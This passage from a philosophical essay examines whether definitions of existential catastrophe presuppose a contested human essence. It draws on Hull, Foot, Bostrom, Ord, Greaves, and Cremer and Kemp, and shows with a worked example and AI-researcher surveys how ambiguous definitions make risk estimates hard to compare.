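| Everyone relies on AI as an outside tool | Not a catastrophe in itself | A small gain | Not a catastrophe if people can still think and decide for themselves |
| Everyone has a brain implant | Acceptable as treatment, but suspect as enhancement | A gain if users stay in control | A catastrophe if someone else controls the implants for good |
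| Everyone gradually replaces their brain | A catastrophe, even if nobody dies | A success if the new minds are conscious and live well | A catastrophe if people cannot refuse; otherwise pluralists disagree |
| Everyone uploads | A catastrophe, and perhaps eight billion deaths as well | A success if the uploads are conscious and live well, though perhaps not for the originals | As for gradual replacement, and uploads must also be free from whoever owns their computers |

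Some transhumanists care more than others whether the original people survive uploading. Someone who follows Shiller and cares only about how good future lives are could accept an overnight upload that killed everyone, as long as they had agreed to it and the replicas were happy. But Bostrom wants people alive now to have the chance to become posthuman themselves, which a process that only created posthuman replicas of them would not provide.

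Nussbaum's list doesn't clearly exclude uploads, although it includes bodily health and bodily integrity. An upload with a robot body, or a convincing virtual one, might have both in some form. But an upload that a company could switch off for missing a payment would not have bodily integrity in any useful sense.

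## Whether the definitions presuppose a human essence

The verdicts on enhancement, disempowerment and merging all vary with what people think is worth keeping in human beings. Some critics suspect that anyone who uses the standard definitions of existential catastrophe has already answered that question, perhaps without noticing. Their charge can be set out in four premises:

1. A definition of existential catastrophe must specify whose future counts and what counts as a loss.
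2. Any way of specifying these assumes an account of what is essential to human beings.
3. People contest every such account.
4. The leading definitions do not declare which account they assume.

If all four are true, a person who calls something an existential catastrophe relies on an unstated and contested view of the human essence.

Among the critics, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp come closest to saying that the definitions presuppose a human essence, though their paper *Democratising Risk*, first released in December 2021, discusses values rather than essences. They argue that the dominant approach to existential risk combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (which aims at the largest total of well-being) and strong longtermism (which can put effects on the far future ahead of the needs of people now alive). They think few people hold all three views. In one survey they cite, under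 a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. They accept that an unrepresentative view may still be true, but think it risky to rely on one when the decisions affect everyone.

Torres objects that transhumanists can campaign against "human extinction" while welcoming the end of Homo sapiens, because they count posthumans as human. Ćirković replies that most transhumanists don't regard human extinction as desirable. That answers a charge about their motives, but it doesn't address Torres's objection to how they define "human".

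The first and third premises are hard to dispute, so whether the argument succeeds depends mainly on the second and fourth.

### Whether Homo sapiens has an essence

The philosopher of biology David Hull gave the best-known argument against a human essence in "On Human Nature" (1986). Natural selection needs variation, so the members of a species differ from one another, and a trait they all happen to share today may disappear later. A trait that every human had and no other animal had would be a temporary accident of history. Hull held that organisms belong to a species because of their place in a family tree. On this view, creatures exactly like us that evolved on another planet would not be Homo sapiens, although gold from that planet would still be gold.

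The biologist Michael Ghiselin put the conclusion more bluntly, saying that, according to evolution, "human nature is a superstition" (quoted in Big Questions Online's *Is There Such a Thing as ‘Human Nature’?*). *Revisiting Hull’s Hullabaloo on the Question of Human Nature* reports that Hull thought human nature would have no ultimate ethical significance even if it existed. He was uneasy about resting human rights on a trait that evolution could remove.

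Michael Devitt defends the idea that species have essences. In "Resurrecting Biological Essentialism" (2008), he argues that a family tree cannot explain everything biologists want to explain about a species. The history of the two lineages explains how Indian rhinos came to have one horn and African rhinos two, but something inside each animal, mostly in its genes, must make it grow one horn or two. Devitt thinks this inner property is at least part of the essence of the species. He accepts that such essences have vague boundaries, since one species can gradually turn into another. His is a minority position, and Stotz and Griffiths report in *A Developmental Systems Account of Human Nature* that almost all authors now agree that no fixed inner essence defines the human species.

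If Devitt is right, biologists might be able to say roughly when the descendants of enhanced parents stopped being Homo sapiens. They still couldn't say whether anything valuable had been lost, because a genetic essence only determines how to classify the descendants.

Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, accepts Hull's point about essences but keeps the phrase "human nature" for the traits that humans tend to have because of how their species evolved. These include walking on two legs but not the belief that water is wet, which nearly everyone holds but learns from experience. A person can lack any of these traits and still be human. Human nature in this sense is compatible with evolution, but it is no guide to which futures are bad, since a readiness to hate outsiders may be one of the traits.

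The Aristotelian view of Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot does provide a standard for judging individual members of a species. On this view, a statement about a form of life can be true despite exceptions, as "cats have four legs" is despite Thompson's three-legged cat. The exceptions can even be the majority. The mayfly breeds shortly before dying, even if most mayflies die without breeding. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot adds that such statements set a standard only if they describe something that matters to how the creature lives and reproduces. A wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective in this sense. Humans need to rely on one another's promises, so a person who cannot be trusted to keep them has a defect too. This view requires neither a trait that all humans share nor a genetic essence, so Hull's argument does little to undermine it.

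Foot's standard applies within a form of life and does not rank one form above another. Failing to hunt is a defect in a wolf but not in a deer, and this doesn't make wolves better than deer. We could use the standard to condemn a society that stunted its people, but not to show that replacing humans with posthumans would be a loss if the posthumans flourished in their own way. A bioconservative who accepted everything Foot says would need a separate argument that the human form of life ought to continue.

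The same is true of Devitt's essences and Machery's list of traits. Even a correct account of human nature doesn't determine which futures are catastrophes without a further judgement of value. This is a reason to doubt the second premise, because the judgement of value might be enough by itself.

### Intelligence as the test of membership

Bostrom and Ord both replace the human species as the thing that has to survive, Bostrom with intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Ord with humans and any new moral agents they give rise to. A critic could say that both definitions still presuppose an essence, though a different one.

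Bostrom defines "intelligent" in a note as "capable of developing language, science, technology, and cumulative culture". This test applies to a form of life as a whole, not to each individual, so it doesn't exclude newborn babies or adults with severe brain damage from being human, as an essence in the traditional sense would. He also says that intelligence is not sufficient for a desirable future, since a species that replaced us might lack other qualities we have reason to value.

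Greaves is more explicit about why these capacities matter. She calls humans special because they have a greater capacity for well-being than most animals, and because only they have developed technology that greatly raised their numbers and living standards. She uses these comparisons to explain why human extinction would probably be a greater loss than the extinction of another species. She adds in a note that it matters more fundamentally that the long future should contain large numbers of beings with high welfare.

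A claim about essence can be distinguished from a claim about value by what would count against it. Bostrom and Greaves would have no reason to change their definitions if someone found a human community that had never developed science, but they would have one if someone gave a good argument that intelligent life is worthless without friendship, or without mortality. Their test of membership therefore expresses a judgement of value.

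Bostrom's definition can still mislead people in the way that appealing to a human essence would. If Finneron-Burns's Stupid Virus took away everyone's ability to reason, humanity would be extinct under this definition, but someone who read about the extinction in a newspaper would not expect eight billion people to still be alive.

The second premise is therefore true only if "essential to human beings" means "most worth preserving in human beings". On that reading, the objection is that definitions of existential catastrophe rest on contested value judgements. Bostrom would agree, since he calls the concept "in part an evaluative notion".

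### Whether potential implies a goal

The word "potential" may also commit the definitions to a human essence. An acorn has the potential to become an oak. It could also be eaten by a squirrel, but few people would call that its potential. Aristotle would explain the difference by saying that living things have natural ends, and the acorn's end is to become an oak. If humanity's potential is like the acorn's, the definitions presuppose something close to an essence, a mature form that humanity is meant to reach.

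Some of the language in this field suggests that humanity has a natural goal. Ord likens a humanity stuck in its present state to a child whose parents never educate it. Bostrom describes civilisation as an epic that is "far from having reached a natural terminus". He also compares the present human condition to a rocket in midair, which will eventually crash unless it keeps burning fuel until it reaches space. However, engineers choose a rocket's destination, so this analogy doesn't show that humanity has a goal by nature.

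The arguments themselves don't require humanity to have a natural goal. According to *Democratising Risk*, Ord takes humanity's potential to be the entire set of its possible futures. That set includes bad futures as well as good ones, so someone has to judge which are good. Bostrom mentions only potential for "desirable" development, and he wants technological maturity because it would let people use resources far more efficiently and create enormous numbers of long and fulfilling lives. His rocket analogy illustrates the factual claim that staying at the present level of technology may not be safe, which people can assess without knowing what humanity should aim for.

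Replacing "potential" with "expected value", as Greaves recommends, helps show whether an argument presupposes a human essence. A transhumanist who says that a permanent ban on enhancement would destroy humanity's potential would then have to say that it would remove most of the future's expected value, which depends on how likely posthuman lives are and how good they would be. Someone who conceded that posthumans would be no better off but still called the ban a catastrophe probably thinks that humanity is meant to become something. A bioconservative who would mourn the human form even if nothing valuable disappeared with it is probably making a similar assumption.

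Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation comes closest to presupposing a human essence, because it includes civilisations in which life is good. Cremer and Kemp object that it puts a billion years of fair and sustainable human life in the same class of disasters as extinction in a nuclear war. Bostrom can reply that an existential catastrophe need not be bad, all things considered. But he also writes that stagnation and extinction are "of comparable seriousness". That is hard to believe of a contented civilisation unless one already thinks it should have become something else or contained far more people. Bostrom's argument about enormous numbers of lives supports the second view, so he doesn't need to assume that the civilisation should have become something else.

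### What the definitions declare

The fourth premise is unfair to Bostrom's 2013 paper, where he states his main assumptions before classifying the risks. Bostrom says he will not try to settle disagreements about value, and adopts a simplified version of one family of theories. He assumes that people's lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value does not depend on when someone lives it or whether that person already exists. He adds that one could relax these assumptions, and later considers existential risk from several other ethical views. He also acknowledges that people will probably disagree about how to evaluate futures that transform human nature, and cites Fukuyama and Kass.

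However, the list omits any assumption about whether posthuman lives would be better than human ones, and Bostrom's claim that foreclosing such lives may be an existential catastrophe depends heavily on that. He defends the claim in other papers, but a reader of this one might not realise how much support it needs.

Critics generally accept that the early work was open about its outlook. Beard and Torres's history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, describes the first wave as resting on an "explicitly" transhumanist worldview. Cremer and Kemp concede that Bostrom's explicit commitments make his position easier to reject or counterbalance. They are more suspicious of later definitions that leave "potential" or "value" open, because readers, and even the author, can miss the values behind an abstract definition.

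Their main example is Ord. They point out that the last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells admiringly on a transhumanist expansion into space. They also point out that the book treats a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe without explaining why a good future needs farms. The question about farming is fair. But the last chapter counts against the charge of concealment, because Ord describes in it the kind of future he hopes for.

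Cremer and Kemp also find a circularity in Ord's plan for humanity to make itself safe first and then work out its potential in a long reflection, because people cannot tell whether they have protected their potential until they know what it is. As a partial reply, they suggest that almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, so people can agree to prevent one before they agree on an ideal. This reply doesn't help with a ban on enhancement, which some people would want to prevent and others to introduce.

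Cremer and Kemp also complain that the definitions leave open how large and how permanent a loss must be. Greaves doesn't cite them, but her threshold α and her account of permanence answer much of this complaint.

The fourth premise is most accurate as a description of how other people use the definitions. Bostrom's headline definition is a single sentence, and anyone who quotes it alone leaves out all three of his assumptions about the value of lives. Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century, and Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction. That isn't Ord's fault, but it shows how easily people repeat a memorable number without the careful definition behind it.

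### The cost of ambiguity

Suppose four people agree on every forecast and expect exactly one of five long-run outcomes. They see a 3% chance that everyone dies, a 10% chance that humans live comfortably but without power under conscious and flourishing AIs, a 20% chance that posthumans completely replace humans, and a 5% chance of a permanent ban on transforming human beings. The remaining 62% covers futures that all four would be happy with. They differ only in which of the first four outcomes they call existential catastrophes.

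| Outcome | Probability | Bioconservative | Transhumanist | Mild pluralist | Strong pluralist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 3% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comfortable disempowerment | 10% | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only posthumans remain | 20% | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Permanent ban | 5% | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Total existential risk** | | **33%** | **8%** | **13%** | **38%** |

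The strong pluralist's total is almost five times the transhumanist's, even though they have made identical predictions. Someone who heard only the totals might conclude that the strong pluralist was much more pessimistic about technology. Averaging the answers would give 23%, which is not anyone's estimate of the probability of any outcome.

Ambiguity can also hide disagreement. Another transhumanist might give a 12% chance that everyone dies and a 1% chance of a permanent ban. This person's total would be 13%, the same as the mild pluralist's, although they think human extinction is four times as likely.

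The problem is worse when people use the totals to choose policies. A campaign might raise the chance of a permanent ban from 5% to 20% and lower the chance of complete replacement from 20% to 5%. Existential risk would then fall from 33% to 18% under the bioconservative's definition and rise from 8% to 23% under the transhumanist's. The total would stay the same for the mild pluralist, who counts neither outcome, and for the strong pluralist, who counts both. An organisation that promised its donors to "reduce existential risk" could therefore keep that promise by spending their money either on this campaign or on opposing it.

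### What surveys ask

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, contains a similar ambiguity. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered its questions. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second group estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome. A third answered the first question with a time limit of 100 years.

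| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question describes a narrower event than the first, because any disaster from failing to control advanced AI is also a disaster from AI advances. The narrower event can't be more probable, yet its median answer was twice as high. Each researcher saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves. But the pattern suggests that the wording affected the answers in ways that had little to do with which outcomes the question covered. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

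The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" is also open to interpretation. Suppose someone accepts the forecasts in the example above and thinks AI would cause each outcome. They should answer 3% if they think comfortable disempowerment is too pleasant to be as severe as extinction, and 13% if they judge severity by how much power people lose. If they also think humans are extinct once only posthumans remain, they should answer 33%. The question doesn't cover the permanent ban, so even a clear answer would not estimate existential risk as Bostrom defines it.

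Forecasts of extinction alone tend to be lower. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ezra Karger and others, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, was 0.38%. Leaving out disempowerment may partly explain the gap between 3% and 5%, but the two studies also used different experts and time limits, so we can't tell how much of the gap it explains.

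More recent surveys have kept the combined wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of putting an adapted version of the first question to the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%. The paper gives several possible reasons for the difference, including a self-selected audience, progress in AI since 2023 and the addition of the word "unimpeded" to the question.

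Before a 2026 meeting of leading figures in existential risk and AI safety, 59 attendees gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their comments show they were not all answering the same question. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future in which humans had deliberately empowered a successor species that kept many human values.

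AI models agree about existential risk from AI much more than researchers do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the first question from the researchers' survey. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect what people have already written, including published polls. The models' agreement is poor evidence that the question has one clear meaning, since a model can repeat a typical number without settling what it measures.

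Clearer wording would not remove all the disagreement among experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. They surely expect different outcomes. The same survey found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, which may explain some of the disagreement. But without separate estimates for each outcome, nobody can say how much of the disagreement comes from different forecasts and how much from different definitions.

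Summaries can lose even the distinctions that a question contains. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the 14.4% average from the 100-year version of the question as "extinction risk", although the question also covered disempowerment. It then correctly warns that people use "doom" for several different outcomes.

### Four remedies

The first remedy is to define existential catastrophe purely by value, as Greaves roughly does, and let people supply their own values. She measures catastrophes against the loss that would follow if humanity died out immediately. Because there are no posthumans yet, immediate extinction would be the same event whether "humanity" means Homo sapiens or all intelligent life descended from it. Her test therefore doesn't require deciding who is human, at least until there are posthumans or AIs that might count. The drawback is that the four people in the example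 could all adopt this definition and still report 33%, 8%, 13% and 38%.

A purely descriptive definition would avoid this by specifying the events that count. Greaves mentions that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both seen possible advantages in such a definition, partly because some scientific settings discourage talk of values. She replies that the only purely descriptive definitions so far are about extinction, which is too narrow. Listing the events one considers worst makes a definition more descriptive, but the choice of events then depends on one's values and beliefs. A bioconservative's list would include the disappearance of Homo sapiens, and a transhumanist's would include a permanent ban on enhancement. Each list would look neutral to people who shared its author's values, which is the kind of concealment Cremer and Kemp complain about.

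Greaves, who has done most to refine the definition, would keep the concept evaluative in scientific work and use it to decide which events deserve separate, more neutral study. Cremer and Kemp, who criticize the definition, similarly want to separate the study of extinction and global catastrophes from the ethics of what makes them bad.

The third remedy is to name the account every time, as in "a 33% existential risk on a bioconservative account", much as economists specify whether they are measuring poverty against a fixed income or the national median. This addresses the complaint about undeclared premises, but the labels are too coarse. Both pluralists in the example could call their accounts pluralist, and their totals would still differ by 25 percentage points. Naming the outcomes included would be more informative.

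Finally, people could reserve the term for a common core of events that are catastrophes on nearly all accounts. Cremer and Kemp recommend distinguishing risks that are threatening under a wide range of values from those that are threatening only under a particular idea of potential. Besides extinction, a plausible candidate for the core is Bostrom's example of a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem with great technology that it never uses. A treaty or public statement needs support from people who disagree about much else, so it would do well to keep to cases like these. Even human extinction wouldn't count as a catastrophe on every account, because some people think it would be a good thing.

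The common core is a good basis for cooperation, but it leaves out much of what a particular person has reason to fear. In the example, it contains only the 3% chance that everyone dies, so anyone who worked on nothing else would ignore 30 of the bioconservative's 33 percentage points of risk and 5 of the transhumanist's 8.

Greaves thought it made little difference whether people disputed which events are catastrophes or how bad they are, but a survey can avoid both disputes. Researchers could describe each outcome without calling it a catastrophe and ask how probable it is. The four people in the example would then all give the same probabilities, 3%, 10%, 20% and 5%, and readers could add up those for the outcomes they consider catastrophic.
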